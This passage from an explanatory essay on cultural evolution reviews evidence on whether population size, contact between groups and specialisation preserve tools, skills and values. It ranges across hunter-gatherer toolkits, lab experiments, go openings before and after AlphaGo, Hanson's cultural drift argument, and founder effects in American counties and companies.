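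Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only Kline and Boyd's study and the 2013 study of farmers and herders found that population size mattered. Of the other six, four found a link only with environmental risk, one found links with both risk and how often people moved, and one favoured a change in ecological and demographic conditions as the explanation.

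The six negative results aren't independent, because one of them is Dwight Read's reanalysis of the same 20 hunter-gatherer groups. Both positive results come from people who produced food, while most of the negative ones come from hunter-gatherers. So the evidence fits a link that exists in some kinds of society better than a universal link or no link.

Collard and colleagues suggest that hunter-gatherers may share information more freely, which would make up for their small numbers. They also suggest population size might matter only above a threshold, since the largest hunter-gatherer group in the 2005 study had about 12,000 people and many farming societies were much larger. Henrich's model and Vaesen's versions of it give little reason to expect such a threshold, because in these models adding people helps small populations at least as much as large ones.

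Specialisation might explain the difference better. A full-time blacksmith has more time to practise than someone who also has to hunt, cook and build. Larger societies tend to have more specialists, so they may have better tools even though fewer people learn each craft. Neither of the positive studies controlled for specialisation. They also can't rule out that better tools led to larger populations by helping people get more food.

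What researchers count also matters. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) distinguishes between the number of steps in making a tool, the number of parts in the finished tool, and the variety of tools in a toolkit. Henrich's model is about how hard tools are to make, which all three measure only indirectly.

Archaeologists have also looked for the link over time. Powell and colleagues used genetic data to estimate when each region reached the population density that Europe had when elaborate tools and art became common there. They expected similar changes elsewhere at about the same density. Vaesen and colleagues object that in the model, skills should improve whenever a population grows, not only when it reaches a particular density. They also cite newer genetic estimates that Africa's population was shrinking when such tools and art appeared there, and that Europe's was at a low point.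 Estimates of populations that old differ so much that they are weak evidence for either side.

### Is the number of inhabitants the wrong thing to count?

Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative studies used census figures, while the theory concerns the number of people who share information, which may be far larger than the size of one group. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, Derex and Mesoudi (2020) cite research on two hunter-gatherer peoples in which a person typically interacted with more than 300 adults of their own sex over a lifetime. A male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males.

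*Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues, 2023) shows how much difference even rare contact could make. It simulates populations that invent new tools and occasionally lose old ones. Larger populations invent more and lose each tool less often. With the paper's rates of invention and loss, an isolated population of *N* people eventually has about 0.001*N*² tools, or 40 tools for 200 people and 160 for 400.

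Linking a population of 200 to one of 400 increased the smaller population's toolkit from 40 tools to about 135. By the same formula, an isolated population would need about 367 people to have that many. Yet a migrant arrived from the larger population only about once every 500 time steps (or every 1,250, because the article gives two different migration rates).

About 55 of the smaller population's 135 tools were ones its neighbour lacked, more than the total it would have had alone. It had borrowed some of these from its neighbour, which later lost them.

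Two populations in frequent contact can have more tools than one population of the same total size. In the model, a single population of 400 has a one in 4,000 chance of losing a given tool at each step. With two separate populations of 200, the chance that both lose it at the same step is about one in four million, and if just one loses it, migrants soon bring it back. Ben-Oren and colleagues call this "cultural rescue". They point out that rescue depends on how tools disappear, and that neighbours who share a climate may give up the same tool at the same time.

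The model probably exaggerates the effect of a single migrant, because each migrant in it knows every tool in their home population. Ben-Oren and colleagues found that if migrants each know only a tenth of the tools, it takes about ten times as many migrants to have the same effect. The model also leaves out the years that some skills take to learn.

Contact between groups is a good reason to distrust census figures, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Ben-Oren and colleagues say that contact would be very difficult to control for, because rare, unrecorded events can have large effects. Derex and Mesoudi point out that a growing population may have fewer tools than a smaller one that is shrinking, because each population's tools still reflect its past size. They add that population size only limits how complex a culture can become, so a large population may have simple tools because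 it needs nothing more.

Each of these points is reasonable. But if a small group has many tools, a defender of the theory can suggest that it had unrecorded contact with others, and if a large group has few, that it grew recently or had no use for more. When any result can be explained this way, results that fit the theory give it little support.

Researchers could avoid this by deciding before a study how to measure contact and which groups count as isolated. Ben-Oren and colleagues expect the link with population size to reappear among groups that are isolated enough or have similar amounts of contact. Kline and Boyd chose islands for much the same reason. They rejected two earlier negative tests because nobody knew how much contact the continental groups in those tests had. A large new sample of isolated islands with no link between population size and tools would be strong evidence against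 the theory.

Collard and colleagues doubt that contact explains the negative results, because they used the same kind of population figures for farmers and still found a link. This isn't decisive, because the farming societies varied much more in size, so errors in counting the people who shared information would have mattered less. A poor measure generally makes a real link harder to detect, so negative results from census figures deserve less weight, though this doesn't show that a link exists.

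### What have laboratory experiments found?

Experiments avoid the problem of unknown contact because researchers can decide how many people each participant learns from. Derex and others did this in 2013 with 366 male students, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students saw demonstrations of how to make a virtual arrowhead and fishing net, then worked in groups of two, four, eight or 16. They could see other members' scores and choose one member to copy. In larger groups, tools were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve, and the group was more likely to keep making both kinds.

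In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. The experiment is therefore disputed, but other experiments also found an advantage for larger groups. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) taught people to edit images and tie knots, and had them pass these skills along chains of learners. Skills held up better when each learner could choose among five people to learn from than when there was only one. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) found that larger groups did better at solving jigsaw puzzles.

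Experiments with paper planes haven't shown a benefit from having more people to learn from. In 2010 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had people make planes after seeing those of one, two or three others, and seeing more people's planes didn't lead to planes that flew further. But everyone had the same total time to look, so those who saw three people's planes had less time to study each one.

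Nicolas Fay, Caldwell and colleagues corrected this in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, an experiment with 543 students. Each learner saw planes from one, two or four people in the previous generation, with the same viewing time per plane. Other participants worked alone, each building eight planes in a row.

| | Change in flight distance from first generation to eighth |
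|---|---|
| Working alone | +1.38 m |
| One model | +1.21 m |
| Two models | +0.22 m |
| Four models | −0.23 m |

The larger groups seemed to have an advantage, because their planes were more varied and their best first-generation planes flew further. People also copied good planes more closely than bad ones, however many they saw. But the more planes people saw, the less closely their own resembled any of them. Fay and colleagues think the extra planes overloaded people's memories, though they note that people may also have been mixing features from several planes.

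Derex and Mesoudi object that this doesn't test Henrich's model, because learners couldn't pick out the best plane and ignore the others. That's true, but Fay and colleagues did this deliberately to find out whether having more people helps by itself. The experiments suggest that more people help when learners can easily find the most skilled person and concentrate on what that person does, but can make things worse when learners have to study everyone. This fits both Henrich's claim that people copy the most skilled and his critics' claim that the effect of population size depends on such copying.

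Several of the positive experiments differ from Henrich's model too, because they let learners combine ideas from different people, whereas each learner in the model copies just one. In some of the tasks, people were also unlikely to lose a skill. Larger groups may therefore have done better because they had more ideas to combine rather than because they had a better expert to copy.

A session lasting a few hours can show that group size affects what people learn, because the researcher changes only the group size, but it can't show how much the same process matters over centuries. The eight generations in the plane experiment were eight people in a row who each built one plane. Nobody trained for years, taught their own children or depended on the planes for food. The researchers also measured every flight, while in real life it may be hard to tell which healer or boatbuilder is best.

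The experiments also compare groups of at most 16, whereas Henrich asked whether 800 learners could keep skills that 4,000 could. They are therefore more relevant to a founding group of ten than to an island of thousands. Even critics of Henrich's model accept that size matters in very small groups.

### When is it better to keep groups partly apart?

People who all talk to each other tend to settle on the same idea. Suppose six people are looking for a medicine, and early on one of them makes a root remedy that works slightly better than a leaf remedy. If everyone hears about it, all six may drop the leaf remedy and start improving the root one. If they work in three separate pairs, one pair may not hear about the root remedy and so may keep improving the leaf one. When the pairs later exchange members, somebody can try the two remedies together and perhaps find a mixture that works better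 than either.

*Collective minds* describes a 2016 experiment in which Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested this idea with groups of six. Participants tried to discover virtual chemical compounds at three levels, with higher levels building on earlier discoveries. Some groups had all six members connected throughout, while others worked as three pairs and swapped members twice. The groups that started as pairs got further.

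Small groups are more likely to lose what they know, which is a disadvantage of separation. Derex and Mesoudi report that in models that include both this loss and the variety that separation preserves, culture grows fastest at an intermediate level of connection. Groups with too little contact lose skills and have nobody to relearn them from, while too much contact leads everyone to do the same thing, leaving less to combine.

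The best level of connection depends on the task. If progress comes only from improving one thing and never from combining two, separation just slows people down. Separation also doesn't produce variety if people rarely have new ideas. Skills that take many demonstrations to learn may also need close and frequent contact. Participants in Derex and Boyd's experiment advanced by combining separate discoveries, so it shows that partial separation can help but not how often it does.

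Some evidence from hunter-gatherers is consistent with this. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes research on the BaYaka of central Africa, who collectively use 32 medicinal plants, though no one person knows them all. They live in camps that occasionally exchange members. In a simulation on real hunter-gatherer networks, this kind of structure sped up innovation. But Derex and Mesoudi point out that the simulation left out the loss of knowledge, so separation could only help in it.

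Other models suggest that size and connection have different effects. In *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, larger populations kept more skills, while better-connected ones had fewer skills but were better at them. The change happened suddenly, at an average of about five connections per person. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025) found that the best performance of a fully connected group rose with the logarithm of its size, so going from ten people to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Adding connections reduced the number of different things people discovered.

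### Does specialisation protect knowledge or endanger it?

A population can also keep its knowledge varied if different people learn different things. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza, 2023) models populations divided into guilds, each with its own tools. A person can learn only so much, so if everyone learns the same things, the whole population knows little more than one person does. With guilds, the population can know much more than any one person, but fewer people know each tool.

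Whether splitting a population into guilds gives it more tools depends on its size. In the model, an undivided population of 10,000 has 6,630 tools, and doubling it to 20,000 adds only about 1,200. Splitting those 20,000 people into two equal guilds would give them about 13,260 tools in total. But 10 people have about five tools and 20 have about 20, so splitting 20 people into two equal guilds would halve their toolkit. With the rates in the model, splitting a population into two guilds starts to increase its number of tools at about 340 people.

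Specialised populations also lose more when their numbers fall. At about 800 people, a population with ten guilds and one with none both had about 2,500 tools. When the researchers let the population vary between 600 and 1,000, the one without guilds had between 2,140 and 2,850 tools, while the one with ten guilds had between 1,520 and 3,580.

Suppose that 20 people chosen at random leave a population with ten equal guilds, each with its own craft, to found a colony. Each guild has about a 12% chance of sending nobody, so the colony will lack about one craft on average. Most of the other crafts will depend on one, two or three people. If the 20 founders had come from a population where everyone learned everything, each of them would have brought nearly all of its knowledge.

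Ben-Oren and colleagues also found, in data on 900 societies, that larger populations tended to leave more of eight crafts, such as metalworking and pottery, mainly to specialists. This supports Vaesen and colleagues' suspicion that specialisation may explain part of the link between population and tools, but it doesn't show how much.

Specialisation and contact may also encourage each other. *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* (2025) simulated 15 groups that started with no links between them. When people had limited memories and could learn from one another, the groups formed at least five times as many links as in the other scenarios. People who can't remember everything have more reason to seek out others who know different things.

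### What happened to opening moves in go?

The board game go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, has an unusually long and exact record for a human activity. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first two moves of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. Counting mirror images and rotations as the same opening, Beheim found 256 openings, eight of which made up 90% of the games. Overall, the openings were as varied as if players had used about 11 equally often.

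More players did not always mean more variety. Variety first rose with the number of players and then fell. It peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now, and the largest player populations had the lowest variety on record. (One period before 1945 was an exception, when only 197 players used an extraordinary range of openings.)

Professionals usually discuss a game after finishing it, so Beheim also used the records of who played whom to identify communities of players. After the Second World War, variety was greatest when there were many small communities, and it fell as players merged into a few very large ones. The models of partial connection predict this pattern.

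One influential person can also remove an option in a highly connected population, because their judgement reaches everyone. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest Go players of the 20th century, criticised an eighth move that had been growing in popularity and had a respectable record of wins. It disappeared from professional play soon afterwards.

Go has only one history, though, and other things changed as the number of players grew. The rules came to compensate the player who moves second, game databases appeared, and people began to play online. Any of these could have changed which openings people used. Variety also isn't the same as complexity or skill. Players may have dropped some openings because they had learned that those were bad.

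Changes in Go after AI surpassed human players help with this last question. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and players began to study with similar programs. Beheim excluded games with AI players and found that the variety of human openings, which had reached its lowest point in 2012, rose moderately. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new families of openings appeared.

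Players may still have learned a lot from AI. Beheim cites research by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, who found that people made better moves and tried more new ones between 2018 and 2021. Many of the new moves may have come after the first few moves of a game.

Later programs learned go without studying any human games but still arrived at many of the openings that people already preferred. So those openings probably survived at least partly because they were good, not just because of luck or fashion. But these programs were trained only to win, so they would not favor an opening for the elegance that players enjoyed in it.

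### Numbers, variety or contact?

Suppose ten people with similar backgrounds have to decide something for many others and want to widen their group. If numbers matter, they could bring in 90 colleagues. If variety matters, they might do better to add ten people who disagree with them. If contact matters, they could stay at ten and consult outsiders regularly.

Adding colleagues has the least support in the evidence. Extra people help if one of them is better than anyone already in the group and the others can recognise this. Otherwise, as with the paper planes, they can make learning harder. They may also add few new ideas if everyone has similar training and talks to one another constantly. Madsen and Lipo (2014), in *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information*, suggest that population size is a "second-order effect" in the real world, where other factors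 often outweigh it. In their model, people have to learn simple skills before harder ones, and culture became richer when experts taught learners the steps they were missing.

Variety in what people know is probably more important than the number of people, and contact with other groups is one way for a small group to get it. Large populations may often do well because they contain more people who know different things. But the experimental evidence for this is thinner than the evidence on group size, and much of the argument comes from models with assumed rates of invention and loss. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares variety with two other sources of innovation, more people with more connections and more accurate copying, and concludes that variety has the most potential but is also hard to use.

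The research on partial connection suggests letting parts of a group work separately before they compare results. In the models, the main drawback of separation is that small groups forget things. Writing down what each part has found can prevent much of this loss, at least for ideas that people can learn by reading.

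## Can values be lost in the way that skills are?

Most of the evidence on population size and culture concerns tools like nets and arrowheads, which people can compare by using them. Henrich's explanation of lost skills depends on such comparisons, because learners have to identify and copy the most skilled person. If nobody can tell whose values are better, his explanation doesn't apply to values, though a small group may still lose them for other reasons.

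### Is there a scale for values?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, some people may understand moral truths better than others, and a population could lose moral knowledge as it could lose canoe building. But learners would have to recognise who understands better. They can judge who fishes well by counting the catch, whereas people who disagree about a moral question often disagree about who has good judgement too. A realist can reply that it is easier to recognise a good argument than to think of one, much as a student can follow a proof they would never have found. That is often true, but eloquence and status also persuade people.

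In Henrich's model, a population that chooses its teachers badly must be much larger to maintain a skill. In the earlier canoe example, about 1,670 learners could maintain the skill by copying the best builder. If they copied a builder who was only half as far above average as the best one, about 2.8 million learners would be needed. So even if there are moral truths, a large population won't necessarily preserve knowledge of them if it chooses its teachers badly.

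Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this kind. They hold that there is no independent standard for ranking one society's basic values above another's, so the founders of a colony might call a change a loss while their descendants call it progress. But anti-realists can still say that someone is good or bad at serving a value. People who want peace can recognise a mediator whose settlements last and try to learn from that person. Henrich's model could apply to this skill whether or not such moral truths exist.

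Some values also bring practical rewards. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Henrich said that people in a high-trust society gain by becoming more trusting, because trust helps them collaborate and start companies. If learners copy successful people, trust should spread in such a society.

Unlike the benefit of a fishing net, the benefit of trust depends on what everyone else does. Suppose that trusting someone earns three points if they trust you back and nothing if they don't, while distrust always earns one. If half the population is trusting, trust earns 1.5 points on average and spreads. If only a fifth is, trust earns 0.6 and dies out. A few unusually suspicious founders could therefore leave a colony with too little trust for it to spread, and copying successful people would then make it rarer. The rewards also don't depend on whether a value is right, and in some societies the same copying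 might spread ruthlessness.

### What could disappear from a rule of honesty?

Suppose a community of 20 people teaches its children not to lie, except in games, to keep a surprise, or to protect someone from violence. The community could lose part of this rule in at least three ways.

A distinct view could disappear. Perhaps only one of the 20 believes that people owe honesty even to their enemies, and none of the children happens to learn it. The simple model of drift fits this case because the view is easy to learn and disappears only through bad luck. The model also fits the loss of a simple preference, such as liking bluntness more than tact.

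The community could also keep the rule but forget an exception. Suppose the exception for protecting someone from violence rarely comes up, so a teacher who knows it passes it on to only 30% of their pupils. If each learner has three teachers and the population stays the same size, each person who knows the exception passes it on to an average of 0.9 others, so it will eventually disappear, however large the population. If it came up often enough for teachers to pass it on to 90% of their pupils, nearly everyone in a large population would continue to know it. The outcome depends mostly on how often people teach the exception, which neither the simple model of drift nor Henrich's model includes.

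People may also work out a forgotten exception for themselves. Someone hiding a friend from an attacker probably doesn't need to be taught that they may lie. A technical distinction would be harder to reconstruct, such as which faults a house seller must disclose and which they may leave the buyer to find. People also sometimes drop an exception on purpose, for example because they no longer think it acceptable to cheat foreigners.

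Finally, people could remember the rule and all its exceptions but become worse at applying them. A doctor who believes in honesty still has to decide how to tell a frightened patient about an uncertain prognosis. A judge may have to decide whether an advertisement is misleading when every sentence in it is true. Such judgement takes practice, and beginners probably fall short of their teachers, so Henrich's model fits this case best. Few people practise medicine or law, so their skill may be as vulnerable to a fall in numbers as that of the guilds Ben-Oren and colleagues modelled.

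Doctors may never find out whether they chose the right words. Lawyers have some help in recognising good judgement, because courts publish their reasons and higher courts correct lower ones. But higher-court judges learned their standards from the same profession, so if those standards slipped everywhere at once, the corrections would get worse too.

### What happens to folk tales and tunes?

Stories and music resemble values more than tools do, because a longer tale or a harder tune isn't necessarily better. Acerbi, Kendal and Tehrani (2017), in *Cultural complexity and demography*, tested whether larger populations have more complex folk tales. They used a catalogue of more than 2,000 types of tale and limited the test to Europe and western Asia, where the catalogue's coverage is best.

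They measured complexity by counting the types of tale each population had, the motifs in each tale of magic (building blocks such as a marriage between a human and an animal), and the details in different versions of two well-known tales. In the Brothers Grimm's version of "Little Red Riding Hood", for instance, someone rescues the girl from the wolf's stomach, but in Charles Perrault's version nobody does.

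In the table, a positive number means that larger populations had more of something. The ranges in brackets are 89% intervals.

| | Main estimate | Using populations around 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of animal tale | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Types of tale of magic | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Motifs per tale of magic | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Details in "Little Red Riding Hood" | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.06) | 0.18 (−0.01 to 0.36) |
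| Details in "The Kind and the Unkind Girls" | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.12) | 0.17 (−0.02 to 0.33) |

Larger populations had more tales, but this may be because they span more regions, each with its own stories, or because folklorists have studied them more. Their individual tales were no richer, and their tales of magic had slightly fewer motifs. This counts against applying Henrich's model to stories. Folklorists believe that tales survive mainly through a few expert storytellers, so under the model, larger populations should have kept more elaborate tales because they had more experts to copy.

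However, the evidence on details is weaker than it first looks. With population figures from around 1900, both estimates are positive and their intervals only just include zero. These estimates rest on fewer versions of each tale, only 27 for "Little Red Riding Hood", so they can't rule out a real link.

Acerbi and colleagues explain their results with a theory called *cultural attraction*, which holds that people mostly rebuild a story from memory rather than copy it, and tend to change it in the same directions. In experiments, people were better at passing on information about danger, social relationships and disgusting things, and they altered stories to fit stereotypes. A small population can therefore keep a story despite poor copying, because the errors lead back to a version that people find memorable, whereas most random changes to a canoe make it worse.

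If values work like this, a colony that forgot it was acceptable to lie to save a life would probably rediscover the exception. In a colony whose founders rejected all lying, each generation would be tempted to add the same exception. Shared psychology would preserve common moral intuitions and gradually weaken the founders' more unusual convictions. This could be bad as well as good, since prejudices also come naturally to people.

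In *The role of population size in folk tune complexity*, Street, Eerola and Kendal (2022) studied 9,378 tunes from a website for players of traditional Irish music, who usually perform from memory. They used the number of users who had saved a tune to their personal collections to estimate how many people could play it. They measured each tune's complexity in seven ways, including its length and how far the melody departs from what listeners expect.

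Popular tunes had more versions, but these varied less in complexity than expected for that many. Popular tunes also tended to be of intermediate complexity. However, popularity accounted for less than 1% of the variation, and on most measures the tendency appeared only among tunes that users uploaded early in the site's history.

Street and colleagues suggest that larger groups of players converge on the music most people like, which is interesting but not too hard to follow. Causation could also run the other way, with tunes becoming popular because they are moderately complex.

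They avoid this problem in their simulations by setting the number of players, from 20 to 1,000. Players occasionally copied each other's versions or altered their own. When copying errors leaned slightly towards middling complexity, tunes moved that way in groups of every size. When errors had no preferred direction, average complexity stayed the same. Larger groups produced more versions, but their tunes did not move in a different direction. Similarly, a bias that everyone shares could change the values of a small colony and a large country in the same way.

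Small groups may even be better at maintaining some kinds of culture. In the simulations in *Simpler grammar, larger vocabulary* (2018), only conventions that were easy to learn, such as words, spread well in large groups. Small groups in which everyone talked to everyone else could maintain more complex conventions, such as rules of grammar. An honesty rule with many exceptions might also be easier to maintain in a close community of 20 than in a country where most people are strangers.

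### What if no version is better than another?

*Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* directly compares culture that has a payoff scale with culture that does not. It simulates camps in central Africa over 120,000 years in one-month steps. Camps move as the climate changes, split when they have more than 60 people, and try to join another camp when they have fewer than 18. They often learn from camps within 20 kilometres and occasionally from camps up to 50 kilometres away.

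Some traits in the model are "progressive", like a tool that works better as people add parts. Each camp has a score that rises by one when the camp invents something and falls by one when it forgets something. A camp can learn only from camps with higher scores. Other traits are "non-progressive", like songs or ornaments, and camps switch among a fixed set of options or copy a neighbour's choice. The article mentions that a trait could also be a shared belief or a "societal value".

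The variety of non-progressive traits depended mainly on how often camps changed them spontaneously. Progressive traits depended most on how readily camps learned from one another, and tools were more complex when there were more camps. (According to the article, this link weakened when distant camps exchanged more, but the reported correlations increase from 0.27 to 0.47 as exchange becomes more frequent.) Regular exchange let camps keep complex tools even when a poor climate reduced their numbers.

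The simulation can't show which kind of trait a value is, because the researchers decided in advance which traits had a scale. Non-progressive traits had none, so a fall in population could never simplify them. The researchers also made spontaneous changes about ten times as frequent for non-progressive traits, which may partly explain why those traits mattered more. Everyone in a camp shares the same version of each trait, so the model leaves out the lone dissenter, whose view a small group is most likely to lose.

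The distinction still helps with the honesty example. Whether people owe honesty to enemies is a choice between options, so it resembles a non-progressive trait. Skill in judging hard cases resembles a progressive trait, if people can tell who judges well. A small group in regular contact with others might keep its skill by learning from better judges elsewhere, but the same contact might change its view on whether enemies are owed honesty.

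### What could hold values steady?

People tend to conform even when they can see which choices succeed. Research that Beheim cites found that Go players choose opening moves partly because they are popular, even after accounting for how well the moves have done. Conformity is probably stronger for values, whose success nobody measures, and it pushes newcomers to adopt the majority's values. Henrich said in the podcast interview that differences between migrants and the majority, such as how far they trust strangers, seem to shrink about tenfold with each generation. If that is right, a founding group that lives within a larger society would find it hard to keep its values unless it stayed apart.

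Institutions can make cultural transmission less dependent on population size. In Joseph Noel Walker's *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, an interview with two founders of the field, Boyd argues that scientific progress now depends less on population size because specialised institutions organise it. Richerson adds that formal education exposes people to far more knowledge than they would otherwise pick up. They were talking about science and technology, but schools, courts and churches can also teach each generation the same values.

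Institutions can also change values, sometimes by accident. Henrich argues that the medieval Church's marriage rules broke up Europe's clans and so helped create a society of individuals and voluntary associations. He has found little evidence that Church leaders intended this.

### Are modern values drifting in a harmful direction?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the forces acting on modern values are making them worse at sustaining societies. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that cultures stay suited to their circumstances only if there are many different ones and the less successful ones die out. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures. If one developed harmful customs, then war, famine or disease might destroy it, and its neighbours would take its place.

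Since then, Hanson argues, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single culture that elites share worldwide. Cultures now rarely die, because of peace and wealth. The world is also changing faster, and activists push for new norms for reasons that have little to do with whether a society can survive with them. He worries about norms that people can't easily change alone, such as those on marriage and children, and he sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign of trouble. He doesn't think the problem extends to technology or business, where people can easily try something different on their own.

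Hanson uses "cultural drift" to mean both random change and a predictable return to human nature once selection stops holding it back. For example, he suggests that people are going back to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less work, war and religion. Only random change is drift in the sense used for the colony of 20. The return to human nature is closer to cultural attraction, and it would affect populations of any size.

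Hanson may exaggerate how uniform values have become. Henrich described a survey of 80,000 people around the world, led by the economist Armin Falk, that found large differences in patience, altruism and willingness to return favours. But elites could still share many norms, and a single survey can't show whether the differences are shrinking.

Birth rates may also have fallen for reasons other than chance or weak selection between cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's explanation of why small families became common in Italy, which is that women learned the practice from their peers and from other women of their mothers' generation, so it could spread even though the women who adopted it had fewer children. This supports Hanson's view that a norm can spread while reducing the number of descendants. But in this explanation the norm replaced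 others as people learned from one another, which is a kind of selection. An article on Mises Wire, a free-market economics website, objects to treating culture as a biological process at all, because culture originates in human minds. That objection is too broad, since people can have reasons for each choice and still produce a result that nobody chose.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view the drift is a problem. Hanson expects insular religious groups like the Amish, whose numbers double about every 20 years, to dominate the world within a few centuries. If they replaced liberal societies, selection between cultures would be working as it should. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that would disappear with it, and that the fall of a global culture would do widespread damage. This is a reasonable answer, but it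 makes his case depend on what people value as well as on which cultures survive.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which is mostly sympathetic to Hanson, suggests that his argument may be circular. He wants to preserve cherished parts of modern culture against natural selection, yet he blames the culture's problems on its escape from selection. These positions aren't strictly contradictory, because a society could, for example, keep open inquiry while changing its norms about having children. But someone would have to decide which values to protect, since that choice can't be left to selection.

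Hanson's forecast is less convincing than his account of the causes. A group that doubles every 20 years grows about a thousandfold in two centuries, but only if its birth rate holds and its young people stay. In response to the post about whose problem this is, one reader suggested that liberal branches might split off from the Amish as they grew.

Hanson also expects innovation to gradually stop as the world's population falls. He relies partly on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Boyd said that population size has diminishing returns, and that he would worry about a world of 100,000 people but regards ten billion as plenty. Hanson thinks Boyd has overlooked relevant work in economics, but concedes that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going with fewer people. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that AI would not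 by itself fix the problem of harmful norms and might make it worse.

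## Did the values of small founding groups last?

In 1973 the geographer Wilbur Zelinsky argued that the first people to establish a lasting settlement shape a region's culture far more than the tens of thousands of immigrants who may arrive a few generations later. The first settlers set up the institutions, and newcomers adapt to them. He called this the doctrine of first effective settlement. If he was right, a founding group's values could survive long after its descendants had become a minority.

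### Women's work in American counties

Haddad (2023), in *Settlers and Norms*, tested the doctrine on norms about women's work in American counties created between 1840 and 1940. Some of these counties, which Haddad calls "new", covered land that had not belonged to any county, while others split off from counties that settlers had already organised. Native Americans had lived in the new counties before settlers took their land by force, and census takers mostly left them out before 1900.

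Haddad defines early settlers as everyone living in a county at the first census after its creation. Nobody surveyed their views on women working, so she infers their norms from where they were born. For immigrants, she uses the share who came from countries where an above-median proportion of women were in the labour force. For people born in other American states, she uses the share from states where women had rights to property and to their own earnings.

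In new counties, each extra percentage point of immigrants from these countries was associated with a rate of women's labour force participation about 0.07 points higher at the first census and about 0.02 points higher a century later. If two otherwise similar counties differed by 50 points in their share of these immigrants, women's participation would be expected to differ by 3.5 points at the start, when the average was only 11%, and by one point a century later.

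Only the later figure is evidence that the founders' norms lasted. The first census counted the settlers themselves, so the early difference may just mean that immigrant women kept working as women did in their home countries. By these estimates, about 70% of the difference had disappeared after a century. The rest seems to have involved beliefs as well as jobs. In surveys from the 1990s, people in counties with more early settlers from these countries were about 28% more likely to think that both spouses should contribute to the household's income.

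Local conditions could also explain the link, if immigrants from these countries went to places with more jobs for women. Haddad therefore compares counties created in the same state and decade, and controls for climate, terrain, railways, nearby mineral discoveries and men's participation in the labour force. The settlers' origins did not predict how many men worked, so a busier economy alone doesn't explain the link. She also uses bad weather in Europe to predict immigration unrelated to conditions in America, and still finds an effect. But this method predicts how many Europeans came rather than what they believed, so it is weaker evidence about culture.

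Conditions in a place can change norms too. *Frontier History and Gender Norms in the United States* (Bazzi, Brodeur and colleagues, 2023) found that fewer women are in the labour force today in counties that spent longer on the frontier. Haddad's results hold after she controls for time on the frontier, so both the founders and frontier conditions may have shaped norms.

The contrast between the two kinds of county is Haddad's best evidence for Zelinsky's claim. In counties that split off from older ones, she found no link between the first residents' origins and women's work. Zelinsky would expect this, since these places already had institutions when the new county began.

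Haddad also found no link in new counties between women's work and the origins of the immigrants living there ten to 80 years after the county's creation. She takes this as further support, but the later population's origins should have predicted women's work at least weakly. Many of a county's residents after ten years must have been there at the start, and she finds that later immigrants tended to go where people from their own country already lived. Perhaps her estimates are too imprecise to detect a weak link.

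A more general problem with studies of this kind is that neighbouring places tend to be alike, so a hundred counties may provide much less independent evidence than a hundred unrelated places would. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated 250 towns with two unrelated traits, each of which varied gradually across the map. Without a correction for the similarity between neighbours, 38% of the simulations produced a link that researchers would normally call significant, when only about 5% should have.

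Conley and Kelly then retested 30 published studies that trace modern outcomes to the distant past. With their corrections, only two were still significant at the 5% level. They stress that this doesn't disprove the other 28, because the data may be too weak to tell. Haddad's study wasn't among the 30. She checked her results with several corrections for similarity between neighbours, but Conley and Kelly found that some common corrections still produce too many false positives. The century-long effect she found is therefore plausible but less certain than her own tests suggest.

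### Do companies keep their founders' values?

Haddad's founding groups were the entire early populations of counties, but companies start with far fewer people. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues identified the founders of 2,389 large American companies and found an average of 1.6 per company.

To measure values, the researchers used transcripts of the calls in which managers answer analysts' questions about a company's results. A computer scored each company every year on how much the language in these calls reflected innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. The company's culture score was the sum of these five scores. The data cover 6,917 companies between 2002 and 2021.

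The scores were fairly stable. When Li and colleagues sorted companies into four groups each year, the top group began about 14 points above the bottom group and was still about eight points above it ten years later. Fixed differences between companies accounted for 86% of the variation that their statistical model explained, differences between chief executives for 13%, and differences between years for 1%.

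Fixed differences include anything about a company that stayed the same during the study, such as its products, customers and location, so the 86% figure doesn't measure the founders' influence alone. A company that makes heart valves will probably talk about quality every year, whoever founded it. Broad industry, the year and traits such as size and age together explained only 32% of the variation, so they can't be the whole explanation. But companies in the same industry can also differ in lasting ways unrelated to their founders.

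The effects of companies and their chief executives are also hard to separate, because most executives in the data led only one company. Li and colleagues looked at 117 who had led more than one. In this smaller sample, fixed differences between companies accounted for 95% of the explained variation and differences between executives for only 1%. This is good evidence that a new chief executive rarely changes how a company talks about its values. It is weaker evidence about founders, because the data usually don't include them.

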